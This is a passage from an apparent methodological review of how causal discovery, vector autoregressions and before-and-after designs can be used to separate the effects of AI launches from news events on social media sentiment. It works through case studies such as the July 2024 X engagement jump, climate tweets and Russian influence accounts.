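| Step on day 91 | 1 | Cannot be separated |

An adoption curve that starts on election day is therefore much easier to separate from the election than a step two days later. But this works only if the election's effect was immediate and constant. Political anger may well take two months to fade after a campaign, which would look just like gradual adoption of a calming chatbot. Similarly, a pulse will absorb any extra reaction to the election in its first three days.

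A daily measure of AI use doesn't rely on an assumed shape. Use varies with weekends, holidays and outages, so a year of data contains many changes to learn from. But use also varies with the news, which brings back the problem of a hidden common cause. An analyst can use the launch date, a single change whose timing may have little to do with the news, or daily use, which provides hundreds of changes that the news partly causes.

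### Methods for systems that change

*Causal Discovery from Heterogeneous/Nonstationary Data with Independent Changes* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) presents CD-NOD, a causal discovery method that allows the relations between variables to change. It adds the date to the data as an extra variable, which stands in for unmeasured things that change over time. The algorithm starts by linking every variable to every other and to the date. It removes the link between tone and the date if holding some of the other variables fixed makes the two independent. If the link remains, something has changed how tone responds to its causes. The algorithm then tests the other pairs, holding the date fixed where necessary, to remove links that exist only because two variables drifted together.

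In simulations with six variables and 600 to 1,500 observations, CD-NOD found 89 to 96 percent of the variables whose mechanisms had changed, and at least 97 percent of the variables it reported were correct. It cannot identify why they changed. Huang and colleagues write that the date is "not a causal variable". If a launch and an election both altered the tone of posts in the same week, CD-NOD would return the same graph whichever event was responsible.

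Causal discovery can help a little more if the launch and the election's end acted through different measured variables. Suppose the launch raised AI use, the election's end cut political news, and tone kept responding to AI use and political news as before. Tone would then be independent of the date once those two variables were held fixed, which would show that the shift came through them. To estimate how much came through each, the analyst would still need periods in which one varied without the other.

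CD-NOD also requires hidden common causes to change smoothly over time. A campaign that builds slowly might meet this requirement, but daily news and a sudden change to a platform's feed would not.

When Huang and colleagues applied the method to ten Hong Kong stocks, they used the algorithm to find when mechanisms changed, then explained the changes by looking for events that matched the dates. Using daily returns from 2006 to 2010, they found changing mechanisms in five stocks. Most of the changes fell near turning points of the financial crisis, which they took as a sign that the method worked. They suggested that an earlier change at Hang Seng Bank, in January 2007, was perhaps due to the bank's new subsidiary in mainland China. But they also found a change at Hong Kong Electric at about the same time, which the bank's subsidiary doesn't obviously explain.

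The effects of sudden events are easier to remove with several datasets. Günther and colleagues' method, J-PCMCI+, pools datasets that contain the same variables, such as measurements from several river catchments. The catchments share the day's weather, a *temporal context*, but differ in altitude, a *spatial context*. For a set of online forums, an election would be a temporal context and each forum's language a spatial one. If nobody measured a temporal context, the analyst can add a separate indicator for every day. With a simple linear test, this amounts to subtracting each day's average across all the forums. The subtraction removes the effect of any event, even a sudden one, that affected every forum equally that day.

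A chatbot launched everywhere at once is also a temporal context, so the daily indicators remove its effect along with the election's. The analyst can instead record both events as known contexts, which J-PCMCI+ tests without the daily indicators, but then the events' overlap in time is a problem again. Using fifty forums adds posts from the two days between the events, but it doesn't add days when only one event had happened. J-PCMCI+ could separate the events if the AI system reached the forums at different times, because AI access would then differ between forums on the same day, while the election's timing would not.

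The method also assumes that no unmeasured context influences both a measured context and the outcome. Growing excitement about chatbots would violate this assumption if it both hurried a launch and made posts more cheerful. Günther and colleagues admit that the assumption can be hard to justify. Analysts who doubt it can treat the launch as unmeasured and still recover the correct links between the remaining variables, but the graph then leaves out the launch.

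*Causal Discovery in Semi-Stationary Time Series* (Gao, Addanki and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for finding causal relations that change on a repeating schedule, as they might if news made people angrier on weekdays than at weekends. The algorithm tries different cycle lengths, groups the days that fall at the same point in the cycle, and tests for links within each group. A one-time launch does not fit any cycle. The method also assumes that there are no hidden common causes and no same-day effects, so it cannot help identify which of two simultaneous events shifted sentiment.

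### Dividing one shift between its causes

A causal graph shows which variables affect which, but attributing a change in sentiment to AI also requires estimating how much of it AI caused. Economists often calculate this with a *historical decomposition*, which divides an unexpected change in a series among its causes. *Structural Analysis of Vector Autoregressive Models* (2023) contrasts this with a variance decomposition, which gives each cause's average share over the whole period. AI use might account for 5 percent of the variation in tone on average, but a regulator asking about December 2022 needs the share for that month.

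The analyst first fits a vector autoregression, the model that forecasts each series from the past of all of them, and forecasts tone from just before the launch. The gap between the forecast and the actual tone is the unexpected change. The analyst then splits each day's forecast errors into *structural shocks*, which are unrelated surprises that each have their own cause, and adds up their effects over time. If *w*(*t*) is the set of shocks on day *t* and Θᵢ gives their effects *i* days later, then

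*y*(*t*+*h*) − forecast = Θ₀*w*(*t*+*h*) + Θ₁*w*(*t*+*h*−1) + … + Θₕ₋₁*w*(*t*+1)

The AI system's contribution is the part of this sum that comes from AI shocks.

The data do not determine how to split the errors. Take two series, AI use and tone, and measure their forecast errors in standard deviations. Suppose that the errors have a correlation of −0.5, and that on launch day AI use is 2 above its forecast and tone is 2 below. Each of the following assumptions fits the data equally well:

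| Assumption about effects within a day | Part of the −2 due to AI | Part due to everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Other shocks do not affect AI use | −1 | −1 |
| AI shocks do not affect tone | 0 | −2 |
| An AI shock lowers tone as much as it raises use | −2 | 0 |

The AI system may therefore have caused all of the fall, half of it or none, depending on what the analyst assumes. None of these three assumptions is safe for a chatbot, because breaking news can raise AI use within hours and Grok can answer within minutes.

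Calling the surprises in AI use "AI shocks" is also a problem because a model of two series has only two shocks. The election, a court ruling and a change to the feed are all combined in the other shock, and the AI shock may also include any event that suddenly sends people to a chatbot. Statistical methods can separate shocks without assumptions like those in the table, for example by using periods when some shocks become more volatile, but the analyst then has to decide what each shock represents. *Identification of structural shocks in Bayesian VEC models with two-state Markov-switching heteroskedasticity* (2024) does this for stock prices, names one of its three shocks "speculative" after examining the estimates, and acknowledges doubts about whether a sound economic interpretation is possible.

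Some economists use historical knowledge to require that a particular shock was the "most important contributor" to a change on a particular date. *Identification and Inference Under Narrative Restrictions* (2021) analyses this type of restriction. It is reasonable when good evidence from outside the data supports it. But an analyst who required the AI shock to be the largest contributor on launch day would be assuming most of what the analysis is supposed to test.

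The effect of a launch is also harder to isolate when people expect it. The usual method assumes that current and past data reveal the shocks, but *Instrumental Variable Identification of Dynamic Variance Decompositions* (2020) notes that this assumption often fails when people receive news in advance. If users post about a launch a week early, the model shows an unexpected change in tone a week before any unexpected change in AI use.

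Lasting effects are also hard to represent, because the effect of a shock fades in a stationary model. A launch that permanently changed the average tone would be better represented by a change in the model's constant terms, but estimating that change again requires the step variable, which overlaps with the election. The standard calculation also fails for some series that keep drifting. *Power play* (2026), a study of European electricity markets, avoids this problem by starting from an anchor date and decomposing only what happened afterwards. An analyst could anchor the calculation on the day before a launch, but would still have to choose how to split the errors.

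### X in July 2024

A reported jump in engagement with Elon Musk's posts on X illustrates these problems. On 13 July 2024, a gunman tried to assassinate Donald Trump at a rally in Pennsylvania, and Musk, who owns X, endorsed Trump on the platform shortly afterwards. Graham and Andrejevic (2024) reported that the jump came at that point, and raised the suspicion that X had altered its ranking algorithm to favour Musk. They measured engagement instead of sentiment, but it is similarly hard to separate the effect of any algorithm change from the effects of the shooting and the endorsement.

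*New Research Points to Possible Algorithmic Bias on X* (Iyer, 2024) describes a study whose data ran from 1 January to 25 October 2024. The researchers looked for a break with a CUSUM test, which adds up each day's deviation from the average, so the running total turns where a series moves from below its average to above it. The break came on 13 July for Musk's account and on 14 July in a separate analysis of 56,184 posts from five Republican-leaning and five Democratic-leaning accounts.

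Graham and Andrejevic then compared Musk's account with other prominent political accounts:

| | Increase for Musk | Increase for other accounts | Musk's growth relative to theirs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views | 138% | 57% | 1.52 times |
| Retweets | 238% | 152% | 1.34 times |
| Likes | 186% | 130% | 1.24 times |

The last column is Musk's growth divided by that of the others (2.38/1.57 for views). Republican-leaning accounts also gained more views than Democratic-leaning ones after the break, but Iyer reports no significant partisan difference in retweets.

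Comparing Musk's account with others removes anything that raised engagement equally for everyone, such as more people opening X after the shooting, but not effects specific to Musk. He had just become one of Trump's most prominent supporters, which would attract attention to his posts under any algorithm. The shooting, the endorsement and a secret change to the algorithm would all be represented by the same step variable, so the break's date cannot distinguish between them. The later averages also cover the rest of the campaign, including Joe Biden's withdrawal on 21 July.

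Pixel Envy's *Potential Algorithmic Bias on X During the 2024 U.S. Election* makes some of these objections. It points out that Graham and Andrejevic mentioned the assassination attempt in their article for the public but not in the paper. It also questions the partisan comparison, because the Democratic-leaning accounts belonged to politicians and the Republican-leaning ones to commentators and Donald Trump Jr.

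Graham and Andrejevic were more cautious than some of the coverage of their paper. The Independent's headline was *Elon Musk appears to have tweaked X's algorithm to promote Trump* (2024), but the passage the article quoted said only that the pattern "may indicate an algorithmic shift". Graham and Andrejevic wrote that without access to the company's systems it was "impossible to know for sure".

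Some evidence from outside the time series supports their suspicion. They cite reports that Musk had about 80 engineers boost his posts in 2023, after one of them drew less attention than a similar post by Biden. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) compared users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones and found that the algorithm amplified Musk far more than any other account. This makes it more believable that X favoured him in 2024. But if X already favoured Musk in 2023, this does not explain why his engagement jumped in July 2024.

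The algorithm could also have contributed without anyone changing it. If more people liked and shared Musk's posts after the endorsement, the algorithm might have shown those posts to still more people. It would then have caused part of the jump, even with no deployment on 13 July.

*Did the Musk Takeover Boost Contentious Actors on Twitter?* (2022), an earlier study of the same platform, found a similar jump in engagement with contentious accounts, particularly on the political right, after Musk bought Twitter in October 2022. It instead attributed the rise to an influx of sympathetic users, but reported that it could not separate this from an algorithmic boost.

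X's internal records could show whether engineers changed the ranking that weekend. X has published some of its ranking code, but Pixel Envy found no public changes since July 2023, so the published code can't show this. Outsiders could have learned more by recording algorithmic and chronological feeds for the same users every day that July. If Musk had only posted more, his posts would have become more common in both feeds. A sudden rise in the algorithmic feed alone would have pointed to the ranking system, but researchers would still have had to determine whether X had changed the system or the system had responded to users' behavior.

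## How causal discovery has performed on simulated and real platform data

Nobody knows the true causal graph of a social media platform, so researchers usually test causal discovery on simulated data first. They write the equations that generate the data, run a method on it and count the method's mistakes. The *detection rate* is the share of real links that the method finds, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of absent links that it reports.

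### Simulations with every common cause measured

Runge and colleagues tested PCMCI, which controls only for variables that seem relevant, on networks of up to 100 series. Except in the two-series case, each network had as many links between series as it had series, and all the links were equally strong. For each network size, they drew 20 random networks and generated 100 datasets of only 150 time points from each. Lags ran up to five time steps, and each test used the 5 percent significance level.

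| Method | False positives | Detection of real links |
|---|---|---|
| Plain correlation | Very high | Below 20% for some links |
| Holding all past values fixed, as in a Granger test | Near or below 5% | About 80% with 5 series and 40% with 20; impossible once series × lags exceeds 150 |
| PC algorithm | Mostly near or below 5%, but up to 25% for some persistent series | Lower on average than PCMCI at every network size |
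| PCMCI | Near 5% | Above 70% for 99% of links in networks of 10 series |

In a daily sentiment series, 150 time points is only five months, so PCMCI's results are encouraging.

Even with a false-positive rate of 5 percent, most of the links a method reports can be false, because most possible links are absent. With 20 series and five lags, there are 20 × 19 × 5 = 1,900 possible links from one series to another, and only 20 of them were real in these simulations. At a 5 percent rate, the method would report about 94 false links. Even if it also found all 20 real ones, more than four in five of the reported links would be false. Analysts can reduce the number of false links with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, but they will then miss more of the weak ones that are real.

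Runge and colleagues also simulated nonlinear links, using 250 or 500 time points. PCMCI can use a test that detects almost any kind of relationship, but in small samples that test is worse at detecting linear ones. An analyst with five months of data may therefore have to assume that effects are linear.

In all of these simulations, the data included every common cause. The results are good evidence that PCMCI can handle many time series and autocorrelation, but they don't show how it performs when the data omit news events that affect several of the series.

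### Simulations with hidden variables

Gerhardus and Runge tested LPCMCI, the version of PCMCI that allows hidden common causes, by simulating a network and hiding 30 percent of its variables at random. They generated 500 datasets for each setting, typically with 500 time points, and compared LPCMCI with SVAR-FCI, an older method.

The two methods did about equally well when series had no persistence. When series were very persistent, LPCMCI's rate of recovering the correct arrowheads and tails was more than 40 percentage points higher than the other method's for links within the same time step, and about 10 points higher for lagged links. Both methods found fewer links as the number of series grew.

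One of their examples shows how a single wrong test can lead to further errors. A hidden variable affects both *X* and *Y*, and *Y* affects *Z* one step later. In all three series, 90 percent of each value carries over to the next step. SVAR-FCI usually missed the link between *X* and *Y* because this persistence obscured what the two series had in common. It also removed the real link from *Y* to *Z*. Later tests therefore no longer held the previous step's *Y* fixed, and the algorithm reported a false link to *Z* from *Y* two steps earlier. Similar errors are likely in daily sentiment data, since moods and news stories also persist.

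Gerhardus and Runge scored both methods against the graph that perfect independence tests would reveal, and that graph can leave some edge marks undetermined. A high score in these simulations therefore means that a method recovers most of what can be learned from the independencies, even if that isn't enough to show whether AI use affects sentiment. For example, a method can get a perfect score while returning AI use o→ sentiment, which leaves that question open.

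### How closely the simulations resemble a sentiment series

The simulated series are about as long as many real sentiment series and have the same problem of persistence, but they are much easier to analyse in other ways.

Each simulated network had one link between series for every variable, so a hidden variable directly affected only one other series on average. But political news affects nearly every series that an analyst of political sentiment might collect. The simulated links were also fairly strong, with coefficients between 0.2 and 0.8. A coefficient of 0.2 gives a correlation of about 0.2 between two equally noisy series without persistence. The writing aid considered earlier had a correlation of only about 0.05 with daily tone, which takes about 16 times as many days to detect as a correlation of 0.2.

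The simulated relations also stayed the same throughout, whereas a launch changes them. A step variable for the launch would add another difficulty because it takes only two values. In simulations with discrete variables, LPCMCI did no better than the older methods, and more rounds of its preliminary search, which help elsewhere, made it worse.

Gerhardus and Runge tested LPCMCI on real measurements from Bavarian rivers, and in some settings it drew a false arrow. They point out that heavy rain causes extreme flows, which probably violate the assumption of stationarity. A political scandal could violate the same assumption in a sentiment series. On the same data, SVAR-FCI found the links between the Iller and the other two rivers, but at almost every significance threshold they tried, it could not determine the direction of either link.

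### Climate tweets and natural disasters

Researchers have applied causal discovery or Granger tests to climate tweets, gun purchases, extremist forums and Russian propaganda. None of these studies measures the effect of a deployed AI system on sentiment, but they show how the methods perform on platform data. In the climate study, some of the inferred causal arrows are certainly wrong.

Marten et al. (2025), in *A methodological approach for inferring causal relationships from opinions and news-derived events*, studied whether topics and natural disasters change the tone of climate discussion on Twitter, and whether denial of climate change becomes more common when politicians who deny it gain power. They analysed 15.8 million tweets with climate hashtags, posted between January 2007 and October 2019, that classifiers had already labelled by tone, topic, aggressiveness and stance on climate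 change. They combined the tweets with a database of 4,913 natural disasters over the same period, then kept only the types of disaster that climate change might affect.

They turned everything into variables that are either 0 or 1 on a given day:

| Variable | Equals 1 when |
|---|---|
| Positive sentiment | More than 40% of the day's tweets are positive |
| Negative sentiment | More than 40% are negative |
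| Aggressiveness | More than 40% are aggressive |
| Denial | More than 20% deny climate change |
| Each of nine topics | More than 25% are about the topic |
| Storm, flood, extreme temperature, wildfire, drought | A disaster of that type is under way |

They also made weekly and monthly versions, then applied five methods. Four of them, PC, PCMCI, vector autoregression (VAR) and Direct-LiNGAM, had done best in an earlier comparison of nine methods on simulated data. Direct-LiNGAM assumes linear effects and noise that isn't normally distributed. Under those assumptions, if *X* causes *Y*, the errors from predicting *Y* with *X* are unrelated to *X*, but the errors from predicting *X* with *Y* depend on *Y*. Direct-LiNGAM uses this difference to find the direction of each link.

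The fifth method, stochastic causality, fits flexible curves to test which of two variables better predicts the other. It doesn't require causes to come before effects. Marten et al. included it because its results differed from those of the other four methods, and they hoped this would guard against "groupthink".

Marten et al. combined the other four methods into an ensemble that keeps an arrow only if all four methods produce it. The resulting graphs still included arrows from tweets to natural disasters, wrongly implying that tweets affect whether disasters occur.

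The ensemble and stochastic causality agreed on two links in the daily data, but they did not agree on any link at both daily and weekly frequencies. All the methods were sensitive to the choice of frequency, even though the tweets were the same.

Marten et al. trusted stochastic causality partly because it produced none of the impossible arrows from tweets to disasters. This is weak evidence in its favour, because the method found no strong connection between disasters and tweets in general and so had little opportunity to get the direction wrong. Its other results were unstable across time periods and data frequencies. For 2007 to 2014, it found that discussion of politicians who deny climate science affected positive sentiment in daily data and negative sentiment in weekly data. For 2015 to 2019, it found effects on both kinds of sentiment at both frequencies.

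Splitting the data by period also raised the correlation between daily levels of denial and of discussion about these politicians, from 0.08 overall to 0.28 in the earlier period and 0.43 in the later one. This can happen when two variables move together within each period but their averages shift in opposite directions between periods. An analyst who pooled the years before and after an AI launch could miss a relationship in the same way.

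To their credit, Marten et al. published their data and code, reported the impossible arrows, and wrote that their findings "highlight the challenges of detecting robust causal relationships in social media data". They also note that disasters may affect local tweets even if they don't affect the worldwide conversation.

### Why four methods can agree and be wrong

Agreement among methods is strong evidence when they make mistakes independently. The study has 13 Twitter variables and five disaster variables, so there are 65 possible arrows from tweets to disasters. Suppose each method tests each arrow once at the 5 percent level and none of the arrows is real. The expected number of arrows reported by all four methods would be about 0.0004 (65 × 0.05⁴) if their mistakes were independent, and about 3 (65 × 0.05) if they always made the same mistakes.

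The four methods are much closer to the second case. PC and PCMCI both used linear partial correlations between past and present values, and a VAR tests almost the same thing with regression coefficients. Direct-LiNGAM infers causal direction differently, but it also assumes linear effects.

PC, PCMCI and VAR all need data on every common cause. The standard version of LiNGAM also assumes that there are no hidden common causes, although Marten et al. describe Direct-LiNGAM as robust to them. Gerhardus and Runge warn that LiNGAM's time-series version might fail when there are hidden causes. If a hidden cause makes tweets rise before disasters, all four methods can therefore wrongly indicate that the tweets cause the disasters.

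The season is one plausible hidden cause. Wildfires, storms, climate conferences and awareness days are all more common at certain times of year. If a regular event in late spring changes the tone of climate tweets shortly before the wildfire season, the tweets will help forecast the fires. None of the nine stages in Marten et al.'s procedure removes seasonal patterns.

Forecasts could have the same effect. People tweet about a hurricane while it is still at sea, but the database may record the disaster only when the storm reaches land, so the tweets come first in the data even though the storm caused them. Marten et al. did not test these explanations, so the source of the impossible arrows remains unknown.

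When a causal graph contains an impossible arrow, analysts can tell that the method has failed. A study of AI use and sentiment would rarely produce such an obvious error. An arrow from chatbot use to anger is believable, and so is one from anger to chatbot use, so nobody would notice if a hidden cause had produced either. Analysts could add a variable that sentiment cannot affect, such as rainfall, and distrust the whole graph if it has an arrow from sentiment to rainfall.

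### What the binary coding may have contributed

Turning percentages into zeros and ones discards information. If two variables with a joint normal distribution have a correlation of 0.15, and an analyst splits each at its average, the correlation between the resulting binary variables is only about 0.10. Detecting the relationship then takes about two and a half times as many days of data as it would with the original percentages.

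Binary coding can also create false links by making controls less effective. In the earlier hidden-news example, controlling for an exact measure of news reduced the false coefficient on AI activity from 0.5 to zero. If the analyst instead records only whether each day had more news than average, the control misses that some above-average days have far more news than others, and this variation still drives both AI activity and anger. If news is normally distributed, the coefficient falls only to 0.27. With 200 days of data, F is about 15, so the false link would be highly significant. In Marten et al.'s graphs, the topics and disasters that serve as controls for one another are all binary.

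Another problem is that each disaster variable records whether a disaster of that type is happening anywhere in the world. The database contains more than 300 disasters in every year. If, for illustration, 150 of them were floods that started at random and lasted a week each, at least one flood would be under way on about 94 percent of days. The flood variable would almost always be 1, and any relationship with tweets would depend on the few flood-free days.

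Both of the paper's reviewers questioned the coding, according to PeerJ's *Review History* (2025). One warned that other thresholds "can give a completely different result", and that a threshold based on the average for the whole period may be unsuitable if the average changes. Marten et al. kept the thresholds, arguing that the variables were mostly constant over the years, so more elaborate coding would not have changed the trends much.

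But they also reported that aggressive and denialist tweets became less common in recent years. A fixed threshold turns a gradual decline into a variable that is usually 1 early on and usually 0 later. That variable will be correlated with anything else that changed over those years, including the data collection. A large share of the tweets came from a dataset that began in September 2017.

If the variables really were nearly constant, the coding would have a different weakness, because it would classify days almost at random. Suppose the true share of positive tweets is always 40 percent. On a day with 1,000 tweets, the measured share would typically differ from this by about 1.5 percentage points through chance alone, and that difference would determine whether the day counts as positive.

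Direct-LiNGAM is especially unsuited to binary variables because it infers causal direction by checking whether prediction errors are independent of the supposed cause. Suppose 20 percent of days are aggressive when politics is not a major topic and 60 percent are when it is. The prediction errors then have a variance of 0.16 on the less political days and 0.24 on the others, so they depend on politics even when the model correctly treats it as the cause.

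Without a reanalysis, it is unclear how much each of these problems mattered. Running the same methods on the original percentages, with seasonal patterns removed, would show whether they still find arrows from tweets to disasters.

### Twitter advocacy and gun purchases

*How advocacy groups on Twitter and media coverage can drive US firearm acquisition* (Slote, Daley and colleagues, 2025) handled several of these problems better. The study kept daily counts instead of binary values and removed trends and seasonal patterns. It applied PCMCI+, which allows effects within a day, to six series covering 2,923 days from 2012 to the start of 2020. The outcome was the number of background checks, a common stand-in for gun purchases. Two series counted tweets about guns, one for nine organisations that oppose gun regulation and one for 11 that support it. The remaining three counted articles in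 ten newspapers on gun laws, mass shootings and violent crime, to control for the news.

Slote and colleagues conclude that tweets by the groups opposed to regulation directly drive gun purchases, but their evidence for this link is weak. The partial correlation between these tweets and the next day's background checks was 0.048, so the tweets accounted for about 0.2 percent of the remaining variation. The reported p-value of 0.092 is not significant at the usual 5 percent level. That p-value may be a misprint, because another link in the same table has the same partial correlation and a p-value of 0.009, which is about what a correlation of this size should give with nearly 3,000 days of data.

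Whether the link appeared also depended on the algorithm's settings. Slote and colleagues ran the algorithm 30 times, once for each combination of ten maximum lags and three significance thresholds, and the link appeared in 16 runs. It appeared in all ten runs at the strictest threshold, 0.001, but in only two of the ten at 0.05. A likely explanation for this unexpected pattern is that the threshold also determines which variables the algorithm holds fixed. With a strict threshold it selects fewer controls, so the link may remain because fewer other variables could account for it.

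The news controls made a large difference. Slote and colleagues also ran ordinary Granger tests on pairs of series, without controls, and got an F of 136 for the same tweets and the next day's background checks. If that test used the same data, this F corresponds to a partial correlation of about 0.21, or 4.5 percent of the remaining variation, and PCMCI+ left only about a twentieth of that association. Ten newspapers are an imperfect measure of the news that gun owners see, so controlling for a better measure might remove the rest.

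Some of the study's most stable arrows point in an unexpected direction. In all 30 runs, background checks appeared to increase newspaper coverage of violent crime a day later, with a partial correlation of 0.105, the largest in the table. Slote and colleagues say they cannot easily explain this, but note that newspapers print stories a day after the events, which may create false delays. If a frightening crime sends people to gun shops the same day and reaches the newspapers the next, purchases will seem to cause the coverage. As in the hidden-news example, the arrow points from the faster-reacting series to the slower one.

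### News and extremist forums

De Kock and Hovy compared two extremist forums, the white supremacist Stormfront and the misogynist Incels, with the Reddit community r/News. Their data started in 2018 and ended in 2022 for r/News and in 2024 for the other two. They tested whether daily news coverage of 50 public figures helped forecast engagement, sentiment and emotions on each forum, controlling for the total volume of news and the day of the week.

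Seven links from coverage to a forum's behaviour were significant, five on r/News and two on Stormfront. Only one involved sentiment, and it ran from coverage of the politician Pete Buttigieg to r/News. The forecast errors in that model still followed a pattern over time, and de Kock and Hovy say that the model's order of events is unreliable.

Three of the links involved George Floyd, whom a police officer murdered in Minneapolis on 25 May 2020. More coverage of Floyd preceded more anger, more users and more posts per user on r/News. The number of users also helped to forecast the coverage, which de Kock and Hovy interpret as a possible feedback loop. But one wave of protests probably prompted much of both the coverage and the discussion, and the control for total news volume doesn't measure those protests.

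In a separate test, de Kock and Hovy looked for words that became more common on one forum before they did on another. Words such as "protests", "brutality" and "cdc" rose on r/News before they rose on Stormfront. The test did not control for news, and they acknowledge that both forums may have been responding to the same events, with Stormfront reacting more slowly.

De Kock and Hovy also estimated how 36 attacks and other events changed activity in the following week, by forecasting what would have happened without each event. The estimated increase in r/News users was 125 percent for Floyd's murder and 129 percent for a shooting in Oakland four days later. The two weeks overlap, so adding the estimates would count much of the same surge twice. They say that a method based only on dates cannot separate the effects of the two events.

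To check for false positives, De Kock and Hovy repeated the analysis with *placebo dates* three weeks before each real event, when none of the listed events was supposed to have happened. With 95 percent intervals, the method indicated effects on as many as seven of 35 placebo dates, or 20 percent, instead of the expected 5 percent. With 99 percent intervals, the maximum fell to two, both in May 2020, when real events may have interfered. They therefore used 99 percent intervals. An analyst who used 95 percent intervals to study an AI launch, without a similar check, could easily overestimate the strength of the evidence.

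### Russian accounts and the 2016 election

Two studies of the same influence campaign reached very different conclusions because one used aggregate time series and the other followed individuals. Before the 2016 US election, the Internet Research Agency, an organisation with close links to the Russian government, ran thousands of Twitter accounts that posed as Americans. Some were bots, but neither study tests the effect of an AI system specifically.

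Damian Ruck and colleagues used a vector autoregression to compare opinion polls with the number of likes and retweets that Russian Internet Research Agency accounts received. According to the abstract in beSpacific's *Internet Research Agency Twitter activity predicted 2016 U.S. election polls* (2019), changes in retweets consistently preceded changes in Donald Trump's poll numbers, and retweets from a week earlier gave the best forecasts. Euronews (2019) reported that every 25,000 retweets predicted a 1 percent increase in Trump's support. Ruck wrote that the result held up in several checks, including one for the popularity of Trump's own Twitter account.

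Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, instead surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users in April and October 2016 and asked after the election how they had voted. They also collected all 1.2 billion posts by the accounts these people followed and counted how many came from the Russian accounts.

Exposure to the Russian posts had almost no relationship with changes in people's views or votes. Compared with no exposure, the estimated change in Trump's vote was −0.18 percentage points, with a 90 percent interval from −1.15 to 0.78. The estimated relationships with political positions and perceived polarization averaged about 0.05 standard deviations. Eady and colleagues could rule out relationships larger than 0.2 standard deviations for 17 of 18 such outcomes.

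A simple equation helps to explain the disagreement. Suppose that the change in person *i*'s support for Trump is

change for person *i* = *a* + *b* × (exposure of person *i*) + error

where *b* is the effect of exposure and *a* is everything that moved all voters equally, such as a debate or a scandal. Eady and colleagues compared people with more and less exposure over the same months. Because *a* is the same for everyone, it drops out of the comparison. In the aggregate series, each week has only one total:

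average change in week *t* = *a*ₜ + *b* × (average exposure in week *t*) + error

Now *a*ₜ varies from week to week, and the analyst can estimate *b* only if these variations are unrelated to exposure, which they probably were not. News that excited Trump's supporters would make them retweet more pro-Trump posts, including the Russian ones. Polls take days to conduct and publish, so the same news would affect their results later. The retweets would then forecast the polls even if they persuaded nobody. Controlling for the popularity of Trump's account would remove this association only to the extent that its popularity measures the excitement.

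Ruck and colleagues warned that they had tested "prediction, not causality" and that a third variable could be driving both series (quoted in Reason, 2019). They also thought it unlikely that 25,000 retweets alone could influence 1 percent of the electorate. With about 245 million adults in the United States, each retweet would have had to influence nearly 100 people. Ruck went further in public, writing that exposure to the propaganda "may have helped change American minds".

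Eady and colleagues' data on who saw the posts make a large direct effect harder to believe. One percent of the users in their sample received 70 percent of the exposure to the Russian accounts, and 10 percent received 98 percent. About 21 percent of American adults used Twitter, so the most exposed tenth of users amounted to roughly 2 percent of adults. To move 1 percent of adults through direct exposure on Twitter, the posts would have had to persuade nearly half of that group. But users who identified as strong Republicans saw about nine times as many of the posts as Democrats or independents, and most of those Republicans probably preferred Trump already. An aggregate count of retweets doesn't show how concentrated the exposure was or which party the exposed users supported.

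In the last month of the campaign, users' feeds also contained far more posts from national news organisations (an average of 106 a day) and politicians (35) than from the Russian accounts (four).

The individual study by Eady and colleagues also has weaknesses. They did not randomize exposure, and they warn that their estimates may not be causal. They knew which posts could have appeared in someone's feed, but not which ones that person read. One percent of their sample is only 15 people, so the figures on concentration are rough. Posts cannot win over people who are already committed to Trump, so the near-zero result is weak evidence of how the same posts would affect undecided voters.

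Comparing individuals also misses effects that spread beyond the people exposed. If journalists had repeated a claim from the Russian accounts and voters had read it in the newspaper, the effect would have been part of *a*, and Eady and colleagues would not have detected it. An aggregate series would include that effect, but mixed with the effects of everything else that happened that week. Eady and colleagues also say the campaign may have done more damage by making Americans doubt the election than by changing their votes.

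Eady and colleagues provide much stronger evidence than the retweet forecast on the narrower question of whether reading the Russian posts on Twitter moved many votes to Trump. Researchers could study chatbots similarly by surveying the same people repeatedly and linking their answers to records of their chatbot use. News that affected everyone equally would not bias a comparison of heavy and light users, but heavy users may respond differently to the news.

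## Before-and-after studies of AI launches

Several studies have looked for changes on social media after the release of a particular AI system. Three from 2026 use Reddit data, and each estimates what would have happened without the release in a different way. A fourth examines something that elections and news are unlikely to affect, which avoids much of the problem of separating their effects from the release's.

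### Interrupted time series and difference-in-differences

Suppose a forum introduces an AI writing aid at the end of November and a second forum does not. Their average tone might be:

| | Sep | Oct | Nov | Dec | Jan | Feb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum with the writing aid | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Forum without it | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.25 |

The first forum's average fell from 0.19 in autumn to 0.13 in winter, a drop of 0.06. But its tone was already falling by 0.01 a month. An *interrupted time series* analysis extends the old trend past the launch and compares it with what happened. Here the trend predicts 0.17, 0.16 and 0.15 for the winter months. The actual values are 0.03 lower each time, so the estimated effect is −0.03. With more data, analysts usually fit an equation such as

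*Y*(*t*) = *a* + *bt* + *c* × step(*t*) + *d* × (time since launch) + error

where *b* is the old trend, *c* is an immediate jump at the launch and *d* is a change in the slope afterwards. The method assumes that the old trend would have continued and that nothing else changed tone at about the same time.

*Difference-in-differences* uses the second forum instead. Its average fell from 0.30 to 0.26, so the estimate is

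−0.06 − (−0.04) = −0.02

The two estimates differ because sentiment on the second forum also dropped 0.01 below its own trend in December, perhaps in response to bad news that both forums discussed. The interrupted time series estimate includes that drop in the writing aid's effect.

Difference-in-differences assumes *parallel trends*, meaning that without the launch, tone would have changed by the same amount in both forums, though its level can differ between them. If tone in the first forum had always fallen by 0.01 a month faster than in the second, the method would give an effect of −0.03 for a writing aid that did nothing, because the midpoints of the two periods are three months apart. The estimate would also be wrong if another event affected only one of the forums. For example, the end of an election campaign might change the tone of a politics forum but not a gardening forum.

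### Therapy and attachment after GPT-4o

Dai and colleagues used a simplified interrupted time series, with no comparison group, on three years of posts to r/ChatGPT. Software found 128 recurring features in the 137,154 posts, such as login problems or privacy concerns. They kept 86 of these and had a language model label every post for each one. They then took the daily share of posts with each feature, smoothed it over 30 days, and fitted a line that could bend only on the dates of twelve major model releases:

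share(*t*) = β₀ + Σ γⱼ × max(0, *t* − τⱼ)

Here τⱼ is the date of release *j*, and γⱼ is the change in slope on that date.

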